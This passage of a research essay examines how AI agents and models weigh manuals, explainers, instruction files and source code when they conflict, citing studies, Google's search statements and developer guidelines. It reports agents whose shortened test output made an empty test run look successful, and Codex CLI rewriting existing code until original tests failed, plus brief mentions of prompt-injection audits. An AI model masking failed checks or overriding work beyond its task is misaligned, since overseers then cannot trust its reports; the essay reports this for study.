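Gen Agent Trust Hub's *gemini-api-dev* (2026), a security audit from 4 March, flags Google's Gemini skill for prompt injection because it contains the phrase "Your knowledge is outdated" and, in the audit's words, promotes "non-existent 'Gemini 3' models". Gemini 3 did exist, and Google published test results for several Gemini 3 models that same month. Gen Agent Trust Hub made the same mistake in another audit six days later and rated the skill a medium risk. It doesn't disclose whether a language model wrote the audits, but a model with older training data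 could easily make this error.

### When the prose contradicts the code

Documentation can also conflict with code that the model has in front of it. The simplest case is a false comment in the code, which has no effect when the program runs. In an example from *CodeCrash* (2025), GPT-4o had to predict the output of a short function that collects items from three inputs. The researchers had added comments saying that the function always returns an empty result. GPT-4o worked through the code step by step and got the right output without mentioning the comments, but then accepted the false comments, contradicting its own reasoning.

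That is a single example from an older model. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found a similar tendency in two current agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol). They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for messages while the code used a logging tool. The agents then had to add a feature to each project.

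The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code usually followed the file despite detecting the conflict, which it pointed out in 79 of 80 runs. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how each text reaches the model. The agent's software presents the file as instructions, while the code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, partly to protect them from prompt injection. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instructions saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices.

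A line such as "Use print()" both describes the project and gives an instruction. An agent that obeys it may assume that the team wants to change its conventions, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents misunderstood the code. It does suggest that an outdated line in AGENTS.md could override an official manual page, because a page that an agent fetches also arrives as tool output. Xu and Wu didn't test that combination.

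Some false statements cause an immediate error, and agents handle those better. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took outdated lines from the instruction files of three real projects. They had agents fix bugs in 732 runs, with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. One line was an instruction to run tests in a folder that the developers had since moved. Agents used the old folder in 78 of the 80 runs with the outdated line.

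The outdated command found no tests in the wrong folder, but the agents often shortened its output in a way that made the computer report success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with this command, its first check of the repair tested nothing. The agents usually found the right folder within a few steps, and across all three projects they fixed the bug in nearly every run. Sonnet took about two more steps per run with the outdated command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. None of the agents corrected the instruction file, so the next one to run the tests would start with the same wrong folder.

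## Where official documentation is wrong, out of date or incomplete

The tests with software libraries mostly treated the official documentation as correct, so a model did well by following it. But makers sometimes forget to update their documentation or leave out things users need to know, and they may have their own reasons for describing a product a certain way.

### Documentation that no longer matches the code

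When programmers rename or remove part of a program, nothing forces them to update the documentation that mentions it. In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) measured how often documentation becomes outdated in this way. They collected the names of functions, variables and similar items from the README files and wiki pages of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. They searched for each name in the project's code as it was when the page was last updated, and again in the latest version. They counted a name as outdated if it appeared in the earlier version but not in the latest one.

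By this measure, 28.9% of the projects had at least one outdated name in their documentation, and 82.3% had had one at some point. These names typically stayed there for years. In Google's logging library glog, for example, a developer renamed a build setting in June 2018, but a wiki page about installing the library kept the old name. When the researchers reported the problem, a maintainer deleted the page.

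One outdated name is a small fault in a long manual. But the method can't detect when a function keeps its name and changes its behaviour, the kind of change Ashik and colleagues found hardest for models.

*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions of any kind between 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects and the comments describing what they do. Programmers often use software to turn such comments into reference pages. Llama 3.1 compared each comment with its function and flagged 17% of the pairs, which the researchers then checked by hand. They confirmed contradictions in 211 functions, about 11% of the total. The true figure is probably higher, because they didn't check the pairs that Llama hadn't flagged.

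One of these functions comes from Hoppscotch, a tool for testing web services. According to its comment, the function returns the highest position number in a list plus one, but the code doesn't add the one. Xu and colleagues point out that an outsider can't tell whether the programmer forgot the addition or the comment is wrong.

The result also depends on what counts as an inconsistency. When the researchers just asked Llama to find inconsistencies, it flagged more than 90% of the functions, often because the comment didn't mention some detail of the code. A comment is supposed to be shorter than the code, so they had the model list omissions separately and discarded them. Developers can also disagree about the remaining cases. *CASCADE* (2026), which describes a tool that generates tests from documentation, reports a function that behaved slightly differently from its description. The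 function's maintainers argued that this wasn't a real inconsistency, because the function still met Java's general rules for functions of that type.

Models also depend on documentation that developers write for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools, such as a weather service. A model chooses a tool by reading its description and can't see the code behind it. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare 17,030 of these descriptions with the code, and it judged 11.2% inconsistent. (Their headline figure of 9.93% also counts tools with no description.) The most common fault was a description that claimed a feature the code didn't have. One tool was supposed to provide local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates.

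The researchers checked 400 of Claude's judgements by hand. Claude had wrongly flagged 8 of 200 descriptions and missed a problem in 5 of another 200. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 13% of the descriptions are inconsistent. 8% of the servers (the programs that provide the tools) accounted for 60% of the cases. Anyone can publish an MCP server, so these figures may not apply to the manuals of large, well-maintained projects.

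### What manuals leave out

Missing information seems to be a bigger problem than false information. *SPRING-5* (2026) cites a 2015 survey of 323 software professionals at IBM, in which complaints about incomplete and ambiguous content outweighed all those about presentation.

In *An Empirical Study on API Parameter Rules*, Zhong, Meng and colleagues (2020) measured how documentation omits rules for parameters, the values that a programmer passes to a function. For instance, the search library Lucene has a function that finds the points nearest to a location. Its documentation states that the latitude must be between −90 and 90, but not that the number of points requested must be at least 1. A programmer who requests 0 discovers this rule when the function stops with an error.

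A study of nine Java libraries found 5,334 parameters with a rule. For 86.2% of them, only the code had a rule; for 10.3%, only the documentation did; and for 3.5%, both did. When the rules in the code and documentation differed, they were usually separate restrictions that both applied.

The 86.2% probably overstates the gap. The researchers' software counted a rule as documented only if the parameter's own entry contained a word such as "must" or "should", so it would have missed a rule in the function's general description.

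Popular sources can fill some of these gaps. In *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built AutoDoc, a system that writes reference pages from Stack Overflow answers. It covers seven kinds of knowledge, including how to use a function, how fast it is, what it requires and what the alternatives are. For each kind, AutoDoc retrieves ten answers. GPT-4o then extracts the relevant statements, checks that the answers support them, and combines them into a page.

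The researchers had AutoDoc write pages about 48 classes and functions from Java, Android, Kotlin and TensorFlow. The pages contained about 1,000 statements, and the researchers judged 96.2% of them correct. They couldn't find 34.4% of the correct statements in the official documentation or infer them from it. When GPT-4o wrote the pages without the Stack Overflow answers, only 12% to 21% of its correct statements were missing from the official documentation.

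AutoDoc also made 38 errors, most of which didn't come from Stack Overflow:

| Cause of the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| The Stack Overflow answer was wrong | 5 |
| GPT-4o misinterpreted a correct answer | 14 |
| GPT-4o invented the statement | 19 |

In one case, someone asked whether Android's MediaPlayer could play MP3 files without a file extension, and GPT-4o turned the answer into a claim that MediaPlayer accepts any audio file. GPT-4o also invented a `delete()` function for Java's linked lists.

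AutoDoc did best on the most popular functions and classes, where 99.1% of its statements were correct and 41.6% of the correct ones were new. For the least popular, these figures fell to 91.1% and 29.4%. With few Stack Overflow answers to draw on, GPT-4o filled the empty sections from memory. Stack Overflow was therefore least useful for obscure parts of a library, where a reader is also less likely to find a good explainer.

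The 96.2% figure may be too high. The researchers checked statements against forum posts, blogs, tutorials and official documentation, so they could have accepted a mistake that many pages repeated.

### Google's advice about AI search

Google controls most of the evidence about how its search engine works, so its public statements are hard to check. In May 2026, it announced a guide for website owners who want to appear in AI-written search results (Google, 2026). The guide rejects several practices that many SEO and GEO explainers recommend. According to Google, site owners don't need to create llms.txt files, break their pages into small chunks, rewrite text for AI systems or add special structured data (labels that describe a page's content to machines). Google also advises against seeking artificial mentions on other websites.

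Google's reason is that its AI features find pages through the same ranking systems as ordinary search. The guide gives no data to support this. Most of the advice is only that Google doesn't require a practice, which is a weaker claim than that the practice has no effect. But Google does write that many of the suggested tricks "aren't effective or supported by how Google Search actually works".

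An outside test supports part of this advice. Seer Interactive's *What It Takes To Rank In Google's AI Overviews in 2026* (2026) examines the first source cited in 7,225 AI Overviews. Seer Interactive, which sells marketing services, had expected pages with structured data for questions and answers to do well. But 14 large publishers that used it on 69% of their pages together received 1.94% of the first citations, while Reddit, which didn't use it at all, received 20.4%. Reddit differs from these publishers in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that structured data has no effect.

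The guide applies only to Google Search. As Search Engine Journal points out, advice that is wrong for Google Search could still be right for other AI agents. According to TechWyse's *Google Publishes First Official AI Search Optimization Guide*, Google's Chrome browser began checking websites for llms.txt after Google had dismissed the file in the guide. The two positions may be consistent, since the file could be useful to agents that browse the web, although the tools Borysenko tested never requested it.

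### Google's statements about clicks

Google representatives said that clicks and data from Chrome users don't contribute to search rankings, Rappler reports. But testimony in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google revealed a ranking factor called Navboost, which uses clicks to move pages up in the results, according to a report in The Verge quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Leak* (2024). Near Media's *Google Ranking Leaks, Long-Tail Citations, AI Overview #Fails* adds that trial exhibits contradicted what Google had repeatedly told the public about clicks.

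More evidence appeared in May 2024, when Rand Fishkin, a veteran of the SEO industry, published *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* on SparkToro. The leaked documents were internal documentation for Google's programmers and covered more than 2,500 modules. They named variables but didn't describe the algorithms that use them. Fishkin argued that the documents suggest Google uses Chrome users' page views to calculate metrics for websites.

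Google confirmed that the documents were authentic. In an email quoted in MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context*, a spokesperson warned against assumptions based on "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information". The spokesperson added that Google had shared a lot about how its search works while protecting the results from manipulation. heise online's *Accidental look behind the scenes* reports that Google declined to discuss the details and didn't respond to the accusation that the documents proved it had lied.

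The leak shows that Google had names and definitions for these kinds of data, but not that it used all of them to rank pages. Some could have been out of date, or Google could have collected them for training or for other products, as The Verge noted in a passage quoted by Slashdot. The documents also don't show how much weight each one has. Whether Chrome data affects rankings is therefore still disputed. The evidence is stronger for clicks, because the testimony describes how Google uses them. How much they matter is less clear, though Fishkin thinks Navboost may be the most powerful factor.

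So an SEO explainer that treated clicks as a ranking factor would have been closer to the truth than Google's representatives. Google has a reason to be guarded, because a full description of its ranking would help people manipulate it. That reason also applies to the 2026 guide, because Google would want to discourage tricks whether or not they worked. But Google knows more about its systems than anyone else, and the studies that Martinez reviewed also found little lasting benefit from rewriting pages for AI.

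### Working code and secure code

Bad advice can also attract more clicks. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure cryptographic code examples from Stack Overflow appear among Google's top results, and that people click on them more often.

In an earlier experiment, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when developers rely on one kind of source. They assigned 54 people with Android programming experience, mostly students, to four groups. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow, and a third only two books. The fourth could use any source.

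The participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks, such as storing a password or fixing an encrypted connection that produced an error. Each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution. One insecure way to fix the connection was to accept any security certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. The researchers confirmed beforehand that every source contained a secure solution. They didn't tell the participants that the study was about security.

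The Stack Overflow group produced working code for 67% of the tasks, compared with 66% for the book group and 40% for the documentation group. The researchers then graded the working solutions for security:

| Source | Secure | Insecure | Share secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 18 | 3 | 85.7% |
| Books | 27 | 10 | 73.0% |
| Any source | 19 | 10 | 65.5% |
| Stack Overflow | 18 | 17 | 51.4% |

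In the experiment, the documentation group (13 people) and the Stack Overflow group (14 people) each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. The main difference is that the Stack Overflow group also produced 17 insecure solutions, while the documentation group more often produced nothing that worked. People usually summarise this as showing that official documentation leads to more secure code, which is true as a share of working code. A failed attempt is better than a security hole in a banking app, but perhaps not in a program that only its author will use.

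Stack Overflow threads often didn't warn people about the risk. The participants visited 41 relevant threads, 20 of which contained ready-to-use code. In ten of those 20, all of the code was insecure, and only three of the ten discussed the consequences. The abstract of the original paper, *You Get Where You're Looking for*, reports that only 17% of the 139 threads visited contained secure code. Judging by the later article, this seems to be the share of the 41 relevant threads in which all of the code was secure.

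All the participants who could use any source opened the official documentation, which made up most of the pages they visited. Yet their results were closer to those of the Stack Overflow group. They often read the documentation first, then copied code from Stack Overflow as time ran out. An agent could do the same, so a log showing that it opened the manual wouldn't prove that its answer came from there. But the experiment studied people, and nobody has shown that language models respond to these sources as the participants did.

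### What a good explainer can add

The participants' comments suggest what each source lacked. Those with the official documentation could often describe the secure solution but didn't know how to write it or where in the program to put it. Those with Stack Overflow could search for the exact error message and find code that made it go away, but some couldn't find an explanation of what the code did. A good explainer can connect the two sources by showing what a feature is for, when to choose something else and what usually goes wrong.

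Software makers can't easily predict where users will get stuck. Acar and colleagues therefore recommend that documentation writers study the questions on sites like Stack Overflow and add secure code examples for the most common problems. Git's developers similarly asked volunteers to report what confused them in the manual.

Explainers can also include tests that the makers haven't published or have no interest in publishing. Seer Interactive's figures are useful, despite their weaknesses, because they don't depend on Google's claims. An explainer that only repeated Google's guide, or another explainer's objections to it, would give a model no new evidence.

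### When source code misleads

A model that checks source code to settle a dispute between a manual and an explainer can easily misread the code. In Xu and colleagues' study, 35% of the contradictions that Llama reported by mistake came from reading a function without the other functions it calls. For example, a comment describes one function as printing information for bug reports. The function gets this information from another function, `info()`, which Llama couldn't see, so Llama wrongly reported a contradiction.

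Code can also lack rules that programmers are supposed to follow. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 10.3% of parameters had a rule that appeared only in the documentation, so someone reading the code might conclude that any value was allowed. A forbidden value might work for now, but the developers could change that in the next version without breaking any promise.

Source code can also be an unreliable guide to a system that is already running. The studies above didn't measure this problem, but it follows from how people install and run software. A program's behaviour can depend on its settings. Git's code supports both SHA-1 and SHA-256, for example, so finding one of them in the code doesn't show which one a particular repository uses. The latest code on a project's website may include changes that haven't reached a user's computer, and a company that runs an open-source program on its own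 servers may have modified it.

Some systems are only partly public. Nobody outside Google, for example, can work out a page's ranking from variable names. Language models are also hard to predict, even when their makers publish everything. The code that runs a model can be short and easy to read, but the answers depend on billions of numerical weights, so usually the only practical way to find out how the model answers a question is to ask it.

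## How much weight each kind of source should get

Official documentation can be wrong or out of date, explainers can be right, and source code is easy to misread. A model therefore needs a rule for when to adopt what a source says and when to check or doubt it. Probability theory is a useful starting point because it shows how many weak sources it takes to outweigh a strong one.

### Ten explainers against one manual

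Suppose there are two accounts of how a program works, and exactly one is right. Before looking at any sources, a model considers them equally likely. It then finds ten explainers that support account A and a manual that supports account B. Each explainer is right about questions like this 60% of the time, and the manual is right 95% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

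Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest to use with odds. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an account by

(probability of the evidence if the account is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false)

An explainer supports A with a probability of 0.6 if A is true and 0.4 if A is false, so it multiplies A's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The manual multiplies B's odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If the explainers make their mistakes independently of each other, the odds in favour of A are

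1.5¹⁰ / 19 ≈ 57.7 / 19 ≈ 3

A then has a probability of about 75%, despite the manual. It would have taken at least eight independent explainers to outweigh the manual (1.5⁷ is about 17.1, and 1.5⁸ is about 25.6).

If all ten explainers copied the same page, they provide no more evidence than that page alone. The odds of A are then 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7%.

A model usually won't know whether the pages are independent, and even a slight chance of copying matters a great deal. Say the model starts out 99% sure that the ten explainers are independent and gives a 1% chance to their all having copied one page. Together they then multiply A's odds by

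(0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 2.9

instead of 57.7, and A's probability drops from 75% to about 13%. This is because ten independent pages of such modest quality would all support the right account only 0.6% of the time. When they do all agree, copying becomes a likely explanation even if it seemed improbable beforehand.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed accuracies. The table shows how many independent explainers it takes to outweigh one manual.

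| Accuracy of the manual | Explainers right 60% of the time | Explainers right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 95% | 8 | 4 |
| 99% | 12 | 6 |

A model should weigh a source by its accuracy on the kind of question in dispute. An explainer could be right about nearly every Git command and still be wrong more often than not about how Git stores data. If explainers are right only 40% of the time on a question with a popular misconception, each one multiplies the odds of its account by 0.67, so each additional independent explainer that agrees makes the account less likely. A manual that is 95% accurate overall may be much less accurate about a function that changed last month.

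The calculation also assumes that only one account can be right. In the dispute about Git, one account describes the object model and the other is a garbled description of packfiles, so counting would not produce a good answer.

### How shared mistakes reveal copying

To apply this arithmetic to search results, a model has to infer which pages share a source. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a way to do this for databases. Two sources that give the same wrong answers probably have a common origin, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Shared correct answers are weaker evidence of this, since both sources may simply be accurate.

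In one example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Two of them copied a third, including its mistakes. A simple majority vote counts these three sources as independent and gets the employers of three researchers wrong.

To see how strongly a shared mistake suggests copying, suppose two pages are each wrong 40% of the time and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If one page copies from the other, it copies 80% of its answers and finds the rest independently. These numbers are again illustrative, but the formulas follow the paper's model.

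| Answers on the two pages | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer | 36% | 55% | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| Same wrong answer | 1.6% | 32% | Multiplied by 20 |
| Different answers | 62% | 12% | Divided by 5 |

Two shared mistakes multiply the odds of copying by about 400, while two shared correct answers only slightly more than double them.

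This approach is circular, since detecting copying requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is what it is supposed to help find out. The researchers' algorithm therefore starts with a provisional set of correct answers, estimates which sources copy, recounts the votes with less weight for likely copies, and repeats these steps until the results settle.

The assumption that wrong answers are equally likely fits popular misconceptions poorly. Anyone who has seen Git display a diff might conclude that Git stores diffs, so ten writers could make that mistake without reading each other. The method would wrongly identify them as copiers, although their agreement would still be weak evidence because the same misleading experience caused all their errors. Pages written with the same language model could also share its errors without copying between sites.

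Odd details shared by two pages are better evidence of copying than the misconception itself. If a second page repeated the sports-betting site's misquotation of Evans, that page would almost certainly have taken the wording from the site or from a common source.

### Estimating a website's accuracy

The calculation also needs an accuracy figure for each source. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, then at Google, tried to estimate this for a large part of the web. They judged each site by how many of its factual statements were true, whereas search engines had traditionally relied on outside signals such as incoming links.

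Their software reduced web pages to three-part facts, such as "Barack Obama – nationality – USA". A fact in the resulting database could be false because the page was wrong or because the software misread it. The researchers therefore estimated several things together, including whether a page makes a statement, whether the statement is true, how accurate the site is, and how reliable each extraction program is. For example, if only one of several programs finds a strange claim on a page, the error is more likely to come from the program than from the page.

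In simplified form, a site's score is the average probability that its statements are true:

accuracy of a site = sum of the probabilities of its statements / number of statements

Those probabilities depend in turn on the accuracy of all the sites that make each statement, so the algorithm again alternates between estimating the probabilities and estimating the accuracies until both stop changing.

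"Knowledge-Based Trust" estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million web pages using 2.8 billion extracted facts. The scores had little to do with popularity. Of 15 gossip websites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, which ranks pages by links, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy.

This was a research project, and the paper doesn't show that Google used the scores to rank search results. The method is also weak for technical explanations, because a statement that many apparently decent sites repeat will look true. A manual that contradicts a popular misconception could therefore score lower for a correct statement, though it may still do well overall if most of its other statements agree with the rest of the web. A three-part fact also has no room for qualifications such as "each commit points to complete files, although Git may later compress them as deltas".

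### Does an authority's word replace other reasons?

The calculation with ten explainers treats the manual as one more piece of evidence, which enough other evidence can outweigh. Some philosophers think this is the wrong way to treat an authority.

Joseph Raz made the argument about practical authority, such as that of a court or an arbitrator, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the decision should replace their own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them, because the arbitrator has already weighed those reasons. Raz calls this pre-emption, and thinks it is justified when people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following the authority than by judging for themselves.

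In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extends the idea to belief. She argues that if people are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons on the matter.

Suppose a manual is right 95% of the time and a model's own judgement is right 80% of the time. If the model overrides the manual whenever they disagree, it will be right 80% of the time. Overriding the manual improves on always following it only if the model can pick out cases where its own judgement is more likely to be right. If it can't, it does best by never overriding the manual.

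The opposing view is that an authority's word is evidence, usually very strong, to be weighed with a person's other reasons. Jennifer Lackey defends a version of this view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), where experts serve as advisers. One of her objections to pre-emption is that if an authority's word replaces all of a person's own reasons, they have no way to recognise the error when the authority says something outrageous.

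Raz had partly anticipated this problem by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. Suppose someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. The error may be tiny, but anyone can see it without redoing the sum. An error of thousands might be impossible to detect without going through every step. Following an authority except when it makes a clear mistake therefore doesn't require people to repeat the authority's reasoning.

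The impossible file size in *Pro Git* is a mistake of this kind. A reader can reject that figure and still accept the book's explanation of deltas. If the installed program rejects a command given in a manual, that is another clear sign that the manual is wrong or describes a different version.

Weighing all the evidence can't do worse on average than obeying one source, provided the weights are right. The case for pre-emption is that they are often wrong. Language models seem to have this problem, since repeating a social media post was enough to make them prefer it to a government source. That is a reason for a model to let contrary pages count less against a manual than a perfect reasoner would. But the model still has to judge which page is the authority on a given question and version, and the argument for pre-emption doesn't make a manual an authority on whether its own product is any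 good.

### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman discusses how someone who doesn't understand a subject well enough to assess claims directly can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of bias, and past performance.

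Goldman's treatment of agreement is close to the problem of the ten explainers. If a guru's followers believe everything the guru says, another follower adds no evidence. A second person's agreement counts only to the extent that this person would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false:

P(follower agrees | guru asserts it, and it is true) > P(follower agrees | guru asserts it, and it is false)

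A writer who takes a claim from another page but runs the command before publishing adds some evidence for the claim, because the test might have exposed an error and the writer might then have dropped it.

Arguments are harder for a novice to use. Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow them may still notice that one expert answers objections more readily. Relying on this seems risky for a language model, because unsound explanations also swayed the models that Pradhan and Goley tested.

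A source's track record can help a model judge it even when the subject is obscure. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculations, but can look up on the predicted day to see whether there is an eclipse. Software offers many such checks, because a coding agent can run the commands on a page and compare the results with what the page predicts. An accurate prediction is evidence that the writer understands the program. It is weaker evidence that the page describes the internals correctly. Sault College's exercise, for example, gives the promised result although its explanation is wrong.

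As for bias, a volunteer who writes a reference manual has little to gain from misdescribing a command. A company has more to gain from misdescribing its product's security, and someone who writes an explainer for search traffic may gain from any answer that attracts readers.

### Why Wikipedia prefers secondary sources

Under Wikipedia's policy against original research, editors should base articles mainly on reliable secondary sources, which contain analysis or interpretation of primary material. Editors may use a primary source, such as a manual, for straightforward statements that any educated person could verify by reading it. To include an interpretation, they need a secondary source that contains it.

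Wikipedia prefers published secondary sources partly because its editors are volunteers, often anonymous, whose expertise readers can't assess. If an editor draws a new conclusion from a court record or a laboratory report, readers have to trust that expertise. In a published secondary source, the interpretation comes from an author whom readers can identify and whose work others may have reviewed. Secondary sources also help editors judge which facts are important enough to include.

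This preference doesn't extend to most popular explainers. Wikipedia's reliability rules exclude most self-published pages, except those by established experts in the field. They also allow an organisation's own publications as sources about itself, provided, among other limits, that the claims aren't unduly self-serving. An editor could therefore cite Git's manual for what an option does, but would need an independent source to write that Git's design is better than Subversion's.

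Language models share some of the editors' weaknesses. They can misread a primary source, as Llama 3.1 did when given a function without the functions it calls. In that situation, an expert's analysis, such as GitHub's article on snapshots, could be safer than the model's own reading of the code. Unlike a Wikipedia editor, a model with the right tools is free to do original research. It can run the program and show the user the commands, so the user doesn't have to trust its expertise.

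### Four policies

When sources disagree, a developer could tell a model to always follow the primary source, to follow the majority, to weigh sources according to the question, or to report the conflict and let the user decide. How well each policy works depends on whether the user wants to know what a program should do, what it actually does, why its makers designed it that way, or what changed between versions.

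| Policy | Intended behaviour | Actual behaviour | Design purpose | Version differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the primary source | Reliable | Fails when the documentation lags behind the code | Good if the makers recorded their reasons and have no motive to hide them | Good if the page matches the version |
| Follow the majority | Weak, because it counts copies | Useful if the pages report separate tests | Weak | Worst just after a change |
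| Weigh sources by question | Favours the specification or manual | Favours a test, then the source code | Favours developers' discussions and independent analysis | Favours release notes and the manual for that version |
| Report the conflict | Often unnecessary | Useful when no test is possible | Useful when motives are in doubt | Can show that both accounts are right |

The simplest rule, to follow the primary source, gives no answer when two primary sources disagree, as with the Hoppscotch function whose comment didn't match its code. The code determines what the function does, but only the developers can confirm what they meant it to do, so a model should report the mismatch if the user plans to fix either.

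The rule also fails when the makers mislead people about how their product actually behaves, as Google did with its denials about clicks. Following most SEO explainers might have worked better in that case, but the court testimony, a single source with direct knowledge, would have been better still.

A model often needs informal sources to explain why something was designed the way it was. Torvalds's 2006 chat explains why Git stores deltas only in packfiles, which the format's specification doesn't need to do. A developer who limited a model to reference manuals would exclude that explanation. Makers' accounts of their motives deserve less trust when money is involved, because a company may prefer to give a flattering reason instead of the real one.

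The majority view is least useful when a version changes. If Git 3.0 makes SHA-256 the default for new repositories, most web pages will keep describing SHA-1 for years. The new manual would be right for someone creating a repository in Git 3.0 but wrong for a colleague who still uses version 2. The model should ask which version the user has, or give both answers with their version numbers.

Weighing sources according to the question does best in all four cases, but it requires the model to understand the question. "How does Git store my files?" could come from a student who wants to know what a commit is or from an engineer whose disk is full. If the model guesses wrong, it may choose an excellent source for the wrong question. This policy is also harder to audit, because a developer can easily check whether an answer follows the manual but not whether the model gave the manual the right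 weight.

Reporting every conflict would avoid some of these mistakes, but it would burden users with disagreements the evidence has already settled. It can also make a content farm look like a credible alternative to the specification. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, provides a ranking that can help decide when to hedge: a confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

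OpenAI gives only this order, but adding numbers shows what it implies. Say a confident right answer is worth 1 point and a hedged right answer 0.8, while a hedged wrong answer costs 1 point and a confident wrong answer costs 3. Compared with hedging, confidence gains 0.2 points if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. It is worthwhile only if

0.2 × P(right) > 2 × P(wrong)

or in other words, if the odds of being right are better than 10 to 1. When the ten explainers are copies, the odds favour the manual by about 12.7 to 1, so the model should simply give the manual's answer. When they are independent, the odds favour their account by only 3 to 1, so the model should give it as the likelier answer and mention that the manual disagrees.

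The threshold rises with the stakes. If a confident mistake loses only 1.5 points, odds of 2.5 to 1 are enough. That threshold might suit a question asked out of curiosity, but not one about a command that could delete someone's work.

### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to use good judgement about documents, search results and tool output. For example, Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless clear evidence shows it is faulty, and should be appropriately sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. This version dates from 21 January 2026, and Anthropic promises to keep an up-to-date version on its website.

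Both examples are easy cases. Trusting a programming tool such as Git means trusting its output, which is different from trusting its manual. A careful tutorial that contradicts an old manual falls between the two examples, and the constitution relies on Claude's judgement in that case.

That is a deliberate choice. Askell and colleagues write that clear rules are more predictable and transparent and make a model harder to manipulate, but often fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also worry that if Claude were trained to always recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. A rule to always cite the manual might conceivably have a similar effect, although nobody seems to have tested this.

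But Askell and colleagues also say that rules make the most sense when errors are severe, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, and when a lack of firm commitments would reward manipulation. Errors about software are rarely severe, but the other two conditions seem to apply to the choice of sources. Models judge websites poorly, and people who practise GEO have a commercial interest in exploiting that weakness. So by Anthropic's own criteria, there is a case for at least a few fixed rules, such as never counting near-identical pages as separate evidence.

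For factual questions, OpenAI wants its models to rely on evidence-based information from reliable sources. That guidance doesn't specify whether a reference manual is more reliable than a tutorial. If a model isn't confident in an answer, OpenAI wants it to use a tool to find more information, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. If the uncertain detail isn't essential, the model should leave it out. For a beginner's question about Git, that could mean explaining snapshots without mentioning how packfiles choose their deltas.

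The Model Spec explicitly ranks some sources, but it does so to decide whose instructions a model should follow. A project's AGENTS.md file is likely to be more trustworthy than a text file in a downloads folder, and a model shouldn't trust instructions on a random web page at all, though the page may still be right about how Git works. In Raz's terms, the ranking concerns practical authority. An instruction from OpenAI overrides a conflicting one from a user, however many times the user repeats it. That authority doesn't make a source's factual claims true, and a model that confused the two might believe an outdated line in AGENTS.md just because it was allowed to follow the file's instructions.

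These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. The August update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions such as "Where does Git keep the diff for each commit?"

OpenAI's developer guides are more specific about sources. Its guide to deep research, a feature that searches the web for many minutes and writes a report, includes sample instructions that developers can adapt. Under these instructions, the model should prefer official or primary websites to aggregators and "SEO-heavy blogs" for products and travel, and the original paper to surveys and secondary summaries for academic and scientific questions. The instructions don't mention software documentation.

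This short list includes Amazon among the preferred sites because of its user reviews, which makes sense because the manufacturer isn't the best source for everything. A surfboard manufacturer knows the board's dimensions but has a reason to exaggerate how well the board rides.

Developers can also restrict sources before the model sees any results. According to OpenAI's web search guide, they can limit a search to up to 100 websites or block up to 100. An example about a diabetes drug allows health agencies and medical databases and lists Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia as sites to block. A developer who allowed only Git's website would get the manual and *Pro Git* and exclude every content farm, but would also exclude GitHub's analysis and the mailing list where Hamano explained how snapshots save space.

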